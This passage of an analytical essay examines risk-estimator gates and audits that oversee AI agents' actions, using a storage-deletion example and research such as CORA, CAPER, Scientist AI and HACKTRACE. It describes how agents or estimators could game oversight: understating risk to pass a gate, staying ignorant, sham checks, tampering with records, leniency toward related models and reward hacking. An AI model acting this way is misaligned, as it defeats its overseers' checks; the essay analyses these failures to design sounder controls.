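A perfect estimator is worth 8, as much as the agent's own perfect check. Once the miss rate m passes about 16%, the gated system is worth less than leaving every volume alone. Auto mode's miss rate of 17% on overeager actions would put the system's value just below zero. Across the confidence interval of 9% to 30%, that value falls from 3.6 to −6.7, so this operator can't tell from a test on 52 cases whether to let the agent delete anything.

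False alarms also reduce the expected payoff, because each one blocks a harmless deletion worth 10. With a false alarm rate of f and a 10% chance of live use, the reduction is 9f. The next table applies auto mode's March error rates to the storage agent, with different chances that a volume is live. It assumes that using the estimator lowers the payoff by 1, whether it has one stage or two, and that the agent finds no other way to do a task once the gate blocks it.

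| Plan | 10% chance of live use | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete with no gate | −40 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Gate using only the strict first stage | 4.0 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Gate using both stages | −0.4 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Leave the volumes alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan differs by column. When one volume in ten is live, the operator should keep the strict first stage and accept its false alarms. The second stage becomes worth adding when the chance of live use falls below about 1.6%. When only one volume in 1,000 is live, the estimator costs more than it saves, although a cheaper one might still be worthwhile.

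Anthropic's choice of two stages makes sense if dangerous actions are rare in everyday coding. An operator whose agent works mostly on production systems should measure how often the agent proposes dangerous actions before copying this design.

### Actions exempt from the gate

A miss rate describes only the actions that reach the estimator. If a share x of the dangerous actions is exempt, the system as a whole misses

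x + (1 − x)m

of them. An estimator with a 10% miss rate is worth 3.1 to the storage operator. If another 10% of the dangerous deletions are exempt, the overall miss rate is 19% and the total falls to about −1.3. Improving the estimator can't fix this if the exempt share is large, because even a perfect estimator is worth less than doing nothing once more than about 16% of the dangerous deletions skip it.

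Exemptions are still useful, since checking every file an agent reads would take a lot of work and prevent little harm. They should depend on whether someone can undo the action, which is Anthropic's reason for exempting edits inside a project. That reason holds only where version control has a copy of the earlier file and somebody reviews the changes.

An operator can also make more actions reversible. Suppose the storage system keeps deleted volumes for 30 days, so the loss from deleting a live volume falls from 500 to 50. Deleting without a gate is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and using a gate with a miss rate of m is worth 8 − 4m. The gate is now better than leaving the volumes alone, whatever its miss rate.

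### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Auto mode's classifier answers yes or no, whereas an estimator that gives a numerical score lets the operator choose the threshold. The operator can use conformal risk control to choose one that limits the average rate of harm. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents that operate mobile phones. Before each tap, swipe or text entry, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1.

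The operator first sets a budget, α, which is the largest acceptable share of proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed. It then needs n calibration cases, which are past actions with labels recording whether each was harmful. Let H(τ) be the number of calibration cases that were harmful and scored no higher than τ. The method sets the threshold at the largest τ for which

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

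Suppose the storage operator has records of 999 proposed deletions, of which 100 involved live volumes, and sets a budget of 1%. Then H(τ) + 1 can be at most 10, so the threshold can let through at most nine of the live-volume deletions. The operator ranks those 100 deletions by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score. If that score is 0.32, deletions scoring below 0.32 go ahead.

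The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the next deletion by assuming it will be both harmful and allowed. If that deletion is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,000 cases, the chance that it is both harmful and allowed is at most 10 in 1,000. This guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but a poor estimator leads to a lower threshold, which blocks more harmless actions.

In a test on 1,075 cases with a 5% budget, CORA allowed about 90% of actions, and 2.42% of all proposed actions were both harmful and allowed. This was within the budget, but a 5% budget would be far too high for the storage operator. Each percentage point of harmful deletions lowers its average total by 4.9, so a 1% budget guarantees an average total of at least 3.1, before counting false alarms, while a 5% budget guarantees only −16.5. The gate is sure to beat inaction only if the budget is below about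 1.6%.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget guarantees that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula measures harm as a share of all proposals, including blocked ones. If the gate blocks half the proposals, up to 2% of the actions that go ahead could be harmful.

The guarantee also does not cover what happens after an action is blocked. CORA sends blocked actions to a second model, which recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user. In one experiment that included this step, the harmful share reached 5.67%, above the 5% budget, probably because some blocked actions later went ahead. An operator that adds such a step should calibrate the whole system with it included.

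Rare disasters are harder still because a small risk budget requires many labelled cases. Even if no harmful case gets through, the formula requires 1/(n + 1) to be no larger than the budget α, where n is the number of labelled cases, so a budget of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 cases. An average can also hide a high error rate in one area. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that a payment agent could meet its overall budget while making too many errors in the field that names the recipient, and proposes a separate budget for each type of field.

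### When the agent adapts

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases. More exactly, it assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Ordinary changes can break this assumption. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, using tasks such as extracting names from text. The fixed thresholds missed their risk target in 14 of 16 transfers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) arranged medical and mathematical questions in deliberately difficult orders, and standard conformal risk control missed its target in 4 of 16 tests.

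Researchers changed those cases, but an agent in training can also change them itself. Just as training can lower an agent's own risk estimates, it can favour harmful proposals that the estimator scores too low. Suppose the threshold let through nine of every 100 live volumes at calibration, and after further training it lets through 30. The storage system's total would then fall from 3.6 to −6.7, although neither the estimator nor the threshold has changed.

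Feng and colleagues can give more weight to calibration cases from the apps an agent now uses most, but they don't claim this restores the exact guarantee. This weighting wouldn't help if the agent's behaviour changed within the same app. The operator can recalibrate on recent proposals, as long as someone finds out which were harmful without relying on the estimator's scores. Leaving the gate out of training would also help, because training would then never reward the agent for passing it.

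### Predicting consequences and observing them

Some estimators try to predict what an action will lead to. This could help with harm that builds up over several steps, each of which looks routine. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that keeps a numerical summary of everything the agent has done and predicts how the next action would change it. The model uses that prediction to calculate the immediate danger and the accumulated risk, then passes, holds or blocks the action in about 25 milliseconds.

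On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of dangerous runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents using tools, it caught 76.9% of dangerous runs, and its false alarm rate rose to 29.4%. The storage operator's total would be 5.9 with the first pair of error rates and −6.0 with the second. DreamGuard also uses a conformal method to set its thresholds, but it calibrates them on safe runs, so they are meant to limit false alarms and don't guarantee a limit on misses.

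An earlier system, *SafePred* (2026), has a language model write out the likely consequences. Its developers analyzed its failures and found that its performance was limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the safety policy it applied. It was also slow in Lin and colleagues' tests, taking more than seven seconds per decision.

Predictions become less reliable further ahead. Zhao and colleagues found that several models recognised far fewer risks when predicting beyond the next action, even where their overall accuracy held steady. Most actions are safe, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Their compulsory gate processed about six times as much text per digital task as an agent with no predictions.

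A gate can appear to work even when its predictions are useless. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to one agent with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, but its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, the safety score reached 90 out of 100 and the completion score fell to 14. An agent that does less has fewer chances to cause harm, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

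Observing an action's effects avoids some of this guesswork. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace and records which files the command changes and what connections it attempts. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

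The value of giving the estimate to a separate model is clearest in a test with 102 dangerous tasks. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command and differed only in the code that the command ran.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
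| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm, but they left the approving model too uncertain to approve the harmless commands. Giving it observed effects prevented nearly as much harm, with hardly any false alarms. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with that classifier, 10.0% with CAPER in its place, and 19.7% with no approval step.

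CAPER blocks outside connections during a trial run because it can restore files in its own copy of the workspace but can't undo a sent message or a deletion on a remote service. It therefore couldn't find out whether another team depends on a remote storage volume. The storage operator could test this by disconnecting the volume for a week and deleting it only if nothing fails.

An estimator that judges single actions well may still prevent little damage over a whole task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks with a hidden complication, such as clearing a user's YouTube history from a browser that held other history worth keeping. The agent caused unintended damage in 17 tasks without a gate and in 15 with one. The gate also stopped one task that the agent would otherwise have completed safely.

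That gate used the best estimator they tried, which had classified about 80% of individual actions correctly. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for an estimator to recognise, so a separate model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Who still has a reason to check

A gate makes the agent's ignorance less dangerous but gives the agent no reason to look for risks itself. If the operator pays for the estimator, a storage agent that submits every volume unchecked earns 10 for each unused volume and 10 for each live volume that gets through, an average of 9 + m. An agent that runs its own check first earns 8. An agent that used to check may therefore stop once the gate is in place, in which case the total for everyone falls from 8 to 8 − 49m.

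The operator can prevent this by penalising the agent for deleting a live volume, even if the estimator approved the deletion and the agent did not know the volume was live. With a penalty of P and an estimator miss rate of m, submitting everything unchecked is worth 9 + m − 0.1mP to the agent, so checking is the better option if P is greater than 10 + 10/m. This threshold is about 69 when the miss rate is 17%, and 210 when it is 5%. The penalty must be larger for a better estimator because the agent is less likely to incur it.

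Using both checks is worth about 7, which is more than using the gate alone whenever the gate's miss rate is above roughly 2%. If the operator instead excuses any deletion that the estimator approved, the agent again does best by not looking.

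## Keeping the separate estimator independent

An external estimator removes the agent's reward for ignorance, but the company that profits when the agent's actions go ahead is often the one that chooses, trains and pays for the estimator. Outside evaluators are in a similar position under the European Code, because the developers whose models they test choose and pay them. Human auditors have long had the same conflict of interest, and a large experiment in India measured its effect on their reports.

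### What auditors report about the factories that pay them

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can close a plant or cut off its electricity. The plants chose their own auditors and negotiated the price, although the rules otherwise look strict. Audit teams need relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports.

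Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the old system, and the other half entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
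- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

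Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were over the legal limit. Back-checks at the same plants found that 59% were. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

The auditors also reported too few very clean plants. An auditor who was only covering up for dirty plants would have no reason to do that, so many of these qualified professionals were probably conducting sham inquiries, writing down a plausible number without measuring anything. Prices also suggest this, because plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, cost about 40,000.

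Auditors reported much more honestly under the new system. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The improvement was incomplete, though, since 39% of particulate readings in the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

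The plants responded by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This estimate is less certain than the one for reporting because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

More frequent inspections seem to have done less. In a report for the experiment's funder, Duflo and colleagues describe a parallel trial that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. Gujarat officially adopted the audit reforms in January 2015, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues.

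### Which parts of the reform an AI operator needs

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks alone would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of real measurements.

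Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus made reporting more honest. When it began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the bonus was too small to explain honest reporting by itself. Travelling to a plant and taking and analysing real samples cost about 26,000 rupees, while moving from the lowest pay band to the highest earned an auditor only 17,500 more. An auditor who cared only about that year's pay would still have done better by inventing the numbers, so fear of losing future work probably mattered as well.

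A regulator could use much the same design for the evaluators who test AI models. It would charge developers a fee, keep the money in a central pool and randomly assign an evaluator to each model. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because probably far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for, say, biological risks. Random assignment does little when there are only two or three evaluators, but central payment and back-checks would still help.

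Using a model as the estimator removes the incentive to win repeat business, but the people who choose the model can still favour leniency. A product team notices false alarms every day because they hold up its work, but it may not notice a missed risk for months. If the team tries five estimators and keeps the one that delays its work least, it will tend to pick one that misses more risks, even if nobody intends that. As with monitoring, a separate team with its own budget should make the choice.

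### Paying for accurate forecasts

A risk estimate for an AI agent's action is harder to test than an auditor's pollution reading. The auditor's report doesn't change what the factory emits, so a back-check can test any reading. A risk estimate forecasts what will happen if the action goes ahead, and if the gate blocks the action, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

The usual way to reward forecasters is a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat payment of $5 is proper but useless, since the forecaster gets it for any answer.

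A common strictly proper rule uses squared error. Let p be the reported chance of harm, and let x be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The score is 1 − (p − x)². If the estimator believes that the chance of harm is q, its expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it disappears when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

Now suppose the operator adds a gate that blocks any action with an estimated risk of 10% or more. A blocked action has no outcome to compare with the forecast, so the operator gives it a score of 0. If the true risk is 20%, an honest estimator reports 20%, the gate blocks the action and the estimator gets 0. If it reports 9% instead, the action goes ahead and its expected score is

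1 − 0.2 × 0.8 − (0.09 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.83.

The rule that rewarded honest reports now gives the estimator a reason to misreport the risk. The estimator would gain even by letting through an action that was certain to cause harm, because reporting a risk of just under 10% would earn it about 0.19.

This scoring also gives the estimator a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose it estimates a 9% chance that a storage volume is in use, and reading the usage record takes no effort. If it doesn't look and honestly reports 9%, the deletion goes ahead and its expected score is about 0.918. If it looks and honestly reports what it finds, it scores 1 in the 91% of cases where the volume is unused and 0 otherwise, so looking lowers its expected score to 0.91.

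The operator can fix this fairly easily by giving the estimator a fixed score for blocked actions too. An honest report on an action at the 10% threshold would have an expected score of 0.91 if the action went ahead. If every blocked action also earns 0.91, the estimator scores highest by passing actions whose risk it estimates at below 10% and blocking the others. Understating a 20% risk to get the action past the gate would earn an expected score of at most 0.83, which is less than the 0.91 for blocking it. Reading the usage record now raises the expected score from 0.918 to about 0.992.

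The drawback is that every report above 10% earns the same 0.91, so the operator can't trust the estimator to distinguish a risk of 11% from one of 90%. That may be acceptable if the operator only needs a yes or no. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision-maker can give a single expert a reason to recommend the action the decision-maker would prefer.

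Using several forecasters brings the problem back. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. The manager asks a series of experts how likely each developer is to finish a project on time, and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast.

The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. The next expert believes that A's should be 70% and that B's is right. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast didn't improve. If the expert pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast. An operator that paid a second estimator for improving on the first one's estimates could create the same incentive to mislead.

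### Randomising the decision

Chen and colleagues show how to restore the incentive to forecast honestly. The decision-maker gives every available action some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecast's score by the probability of the action that was chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

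For the gate, this could mean releasing one in every 100 actions that it would otherwise block, and multiplying the estimator's score by 100 for those actions. An honest report of 20% then has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 × 0.84 = 0.84, while a report of 9% still has an expected score of 0.83. The honest report scores slightly higher because the estimator can no longer raise its score by influencing which outcomes the operator sees.

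Without this randomness, no reward scheme can make every forecast in such a market honest. If an action has no chance of happening, no outcome can show whether the forecast about it was accurate, so an expert gains nothing by getting it right.

The storage operator could tolerate random releases. If a perfect estimator blocks deletion of the 10% of volumes that are live, and the gate releases one in 100 of those deletions anyway, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × 490 = 0.49 per proposed deletion. The total for everyone falls from 8 to about 7.5. But if an action would cause a loss of 1,000,000, releasing it one time in 100 causes an average loss of 10,000. Nobody should accept any rate of random release for an action that might start a pandemic.

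Making releases rarer causes a different problem, because the estimator's training then depends on very rare and very large rewards. If the gate releases one blocked action in 10,000, it must multiply the score by 10,000 each time. Chen and colleagues show that the most a decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance of some action approaches zero.

A sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, avoids much of this. The operator can run a random sample of proposed actions there, including blocked ones, and score the estimator on the results. Every forecast then has some chance of being tested, and no real data is at risk. CAPER's trial runs could supply such scores, as could disconnecting a remote volume for a week.

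This method's weakness is that it trains the estimator to predict what the sandbox shows. Suppose an action has a 20% chance of causing damage that appears only after six months. The sandbox trial will always end before any damage appears, so training will treat a correct estimate of 20% as an error and push it towards zero. The operator can limit this problem by using the sandbox to score only estimates of harms it can reveal, and using other evidence for the rest.

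Scoring rules also can't replace the financial reforms that worked in Gujarat. Chen and colleagues assume the experts don't care which action the decision-maker takes. In the example with random releases, the estimator gained only about 0.01 by being honest. That gain is much too small to matter if the company that trains the estimator earns more when actions go ahead.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

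A more radical approach is never to reward the estimator for any effect of its answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for its safety.

It centres on a predictor that answers questions with probabilities. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from fixed initial beliefs (the prior) and updating them on a fixed dataset. The predictor can forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers, but training never favours one version of it over another because of what its answers led to. Developers can't even choose between versions by comparing their errors after deployment, although they can train a new predictor on a larger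 dataset that includes later observations.

Such a predictor would have no incentive to report 9% when its estimate is 20%, because it would not be rewarded for getting an action past the gate.

The developers would also label the data so that the predictor doesn't learn to imitate people, whose words often serve their goals. For most text, the label would record only that somebody made a claim. If a request described a volume as "unused", the data would record that the request's author called it unused, and the predictor would judge separately whether that was true. This would help against agents that build the conclusion into the request. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling should achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

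Ordinary software around the predictor then acts as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event, H. The software asks the predictor how likely H is if the system releases an answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold that the designers choose. The same comparison can apply to an agent's proposed actions.

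This formula is more sensitive to changes in small risks than in large ones. Raising the chance of H from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would stop the first increase and allow the second, even though the second adds 100 times as much expected harm. An operator who cares about expected losses would need to add a limit on the absolute increase in risk.

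### How much the safety theorem proves

Training a model involves chance, so it might happen to produce a predictor that understates harm in a systematic way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem limits the probability that training has produced such a predictor at any given step:

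P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The definition of R groups all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor is still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

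Within each band, training can raise the dangerous share to at most C × R, so the average across all bands can't exceed C × R either. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

They argue that R is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong judgements about each user, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

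This number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treats slow emotional manipulation as harmless, for example, could make most of the 10,000 errors for that one reason. Counting the errors can therefore make a dangerous predictor seem far less likely than it is.

The argument for a small C is that training never rewards outcomes in the world, so it contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. This is a good reason to think that training won't steer towards them, but they could still share some feature that training favours by accident. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training losses. Finding many would be strong evidence against a small C, although a search that found none wouldn't prove that C is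 small.

The argument for the theorem also concerns only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it offers little to the storage operator, who can lose 500 from one wrong answer. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, queries designed to fool the predictor, the safety of agents built around the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The theorem's most important limit for addressing strategic ignorance is that it measures danger by the ideal posterior, which depends on the dataset. If nothing in the data points to a risk, the ideal posterior won't reflect it, and a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would be safe enough over a whole deployment, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk.

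A developer that would rather not know about a danger could leave incident reports and failed tests out of the predictor's dataset. The predictor would then estimate a low risk even if it worked correctly. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody selects the data to mislead the predictor, but someone outside the product team would have to enforce that. The gate that blocks actions creates a similar gap without any bad intent, because the outcomes of blocked actions never enter the data.

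### Using the most pessimistic plausible theory

An earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), tries to limit the true risk of harm instead of the risk according to an ideal posterior. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the members' forecasts are averaged, the majority could outweigh a correct minority. The highest forecast of harm would never be too low, but one absurd theory could then block everything. As a compromise, the paper proposes using the highest forecast among the theories that are still plausible given the data.

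An invented example for the storage operator shows the difference.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that this volume is live |
|---|---|---|
| Only recently active volumes are in use | 70% | 1% |
| Some quiet volumes hold monthly reports | 25% | 5% |
| A yearly backup uses volumes like this one | 5% | 60% |

A gate with a 10% threshold would allow the deletion if it used the average forecast, which is about 5%, but would block it if it used the most pessimistic theory in the table, which gives a 60% chance of live use.

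Bengio and colleagues prove two versions of the bound. The simpler one assumes the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. The gate multiplies each theory's probability by its forecast of harm and uses the theory with the highest product, which here is the yearly backup. With enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than that theory's forecast.

An agent's observations don't fit this assumption, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. The second version drops the assumption. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps each theory that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and the theories above it. With probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest forecast among the remaining theories is never below the true chance of harm, provided that

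α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

In the table, the yearly backup has 5% of the combined probability. Setting α at 4% keeps it, but setting α at 10% removes it, and the gate then allows the deletion. For the operator to be 95% sure of the bound when the true theory had a prior probability of 1%, α must be below 0.05%. The gate then has to include many improbable theories, some of which will predict harm from almost anything.

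This happened in their experiment, a simulated game of up to 25 rounds. An agent chose repeatedly from ten options whose rewards it had to learn, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the gate prevented nearly all explosions but rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed about as well as a gate that used the average forecast, so the guarantee brought no clear practical advantage.

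The bound also fails if the true theory isn't on the list. If nobody who built the estimator thought of yearly backups, being pessimistic about the listed theories may not help. The 2026 theorem holds even if the true theory isn't listed, but only because it measures safety against the posterior, which would also leave out the backups.

The cautious gate in the 2024 paper offers some protection against agents that hide damage. As long as an operator's records are accurate, the theory that an action causes harm fits the data exactly as well as the theory that it causes *recorded* harm. If α is small enough, the gate will very probably keep both theories, so it could block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory treats tampering as harmful. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an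 agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimator.

### When the agent and the estimator make the same mistake

Even an estimator with no reason to lie may have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose the storage agent's own check misses 20% of live volumes, an estimator also misses 20%, and each check costs 1. If their errors are unrelated, both checks miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of live volumes. In general, if the agent's miss rate is a, the estimator's is m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

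am + ρ√(a(1 − a)m(1 − m)).

A correlation of 0 means a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more likely. Here, a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same volumes. The table assumes neither check raises false alarms.

| Correlation between misses | Live volumes that both miss | Worth to everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 16% | −0.8 |
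| 1 | 20% | −2.8 |

Either check alone loses money, with a value of −1.8. Adding a second check makes the system worthwhile if the two checks' errors are unrelated. Once the correlation between their errors passes about 0.64, it would be better to leave every volume alone, and above about 0.87 the second check costs more than it saves.

In Anthropic's study of human testers, the testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise as dangerous. The errors of two language models probably overlap more than those of a person and a model, since language models often learn from much of the same text by similar methods.

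The OSGuard test suggests the same thing. Its estimator classified single actions correctly about 80% of the time. If it had caught harm at that rate, the gate would have cut damaging runs from 17 to three or four, but it cut them only to 15. The two measures come from different sets of actions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

This happens partly because a capable agent avoids the easy cases itself. Suppose an estimator misses 5% of obvious dangers and 60% of subtle ones, and that nine out of ten dangers in its test set are obvious. Its measured miss rate is 10.5%. If the agent already avoids all the obvious dangers, only subtle ones reach the estimator, which misses 60% of them. An operator should therefore measure the miss rate on dangerous actions that the current agent has proposed, and repeat the measurement whenever the agent changes.

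A model might also be too lenient towards a copy of itself or a closely related model, because both would accept the same plans and excuses. Hiding the agent's explanations, as auto mode does, removes some of this risk. An operator can test for the rest by having several companies' models attempt the same tasks, then comparing how often the estimator misses dangerous actions by models from its own family with how often it misses equally dangerous actions by the others.

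Buying the estimator from a different company may reduce the number of mistakes the two models share, but giving it different evidence seems more reliable. If a request wrongly describes a volume as unused and both models see only the request, they are likely to make the same mistake no matter who trained them. A simple program that counts recent reads and writes on the volume can't make that mistake, although it will make other mistakes.

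Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing a second estimator. Suppose the first one misses 20% of live volumes. One candidate misses 10%, but the first estimator misses all of those too, so the pair misses 10%. Another candidate misses 30% overall but catches four-fifths of what the first one misses, so the pair misses 4%. The less accurate candidate is the better choice, but the operator can find this out only by checking some of the actions the first estimator let through.

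## Auditing the assessments that were skipped

Checking a sample of approved actions tests the estimator, but many actions never reach it. Operators exempt routine actions from their gates, and agents decide that some tasks are too safe to need a check. Most of these decisions are sensible, but exemptions can hide strategic ignorance, as they did when TD Bank left most of its transactions unmonitored.

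An operator can allow exemptions and audit them afterwards:

1. A log records every action that went ahead without a risk assessment, with the agent's reason if it gave one.
2. Software draws a random sample from the log.
3. An auditor, who may be a person or a separate model, fully assesses each sampled action, using the records as they stood just before it.
4. The operator penalises the agent for each unjustified skip, whether or not any harm followed.

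A skip is unjustified if the assessment would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. The storage agent need not check an empty volume it created a minute ago, but it should check an old volume that has a 10% chance of being in use. Nine out of ten unchecked deletions of such old volumes do no damage, so penalising only the skips that cause damage would miss most of the unjustified ones. If the operator exempted that type of action from assessment, an unjustified skip is a reason to end the exemption rather than penalise the agent.

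### Who keeps the log

An agent that logged its own skipped assessments could leave out the worst ones. It might also have nothing to record because it never considered an assessment. The storage system can avoid both problems by listing every deletion it carried out and crossing off those with an assessment on file, which leaves the deletions that were never assessed.

Operators shouldn't choose which cases to audit entirely from the agent's reports either. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied models that had to report which factors had influenced their answers. When the chance of an audit depended on the report, a simulated rational agent hid some of the factors. Adding a minimum audit rate that applied regardless of the report made the agent truthful again. Real language models also hid more factors under report-dependent audits, though the pattern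 was less exact. Similarly, if an operator audits only the skips that an agent labels "uncertain", the agent will probably start to use that label less.

*HACKTRACE* (2026) compared two penalties for a small model that could cheat on programming tasks. After long training, the cheating rate was 50.9% with a penalty based on self-reports and 0.0% with one based on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. But when the penalty was half as large, the detector did worse than the self-reports.

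### Setting the audit rate and the penalty

The storage agent gets 10 if it skips the check and 8 if it checks. If the operator audits a share a of skips and deducts a penalty F for each unjustified one it finds, an unjustified skip is worth 10 − aF on average. The agent therefore checks if aF is greater than 2. With a 5% audit rate, the penalty must be above 40.

But the agent could also make a sham inquiry. If a sham costs it 0.1, it gets 9.9, and the deletion disappears from the list of skips because there is now an assessment on file. Auditors therefore have to sample recorded checks as well as skips. If they recognise a share d of the shams they examine, the agent prefers a real check when

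a × d × F > 1.9.

The value of d depends on how the auditors work. If they repeat the check properly and compare the results, they will catch only one sham in ten, because a sham that always reports "unused" will be right nine times out of ten. They could instead try the agent's method on a volume they know is live. A method that checks at three in the morning for activity in the past five minutes would usually fail that test. The table shows what the penalty must exceed in each case, assuming that testing the method exposes every sham.

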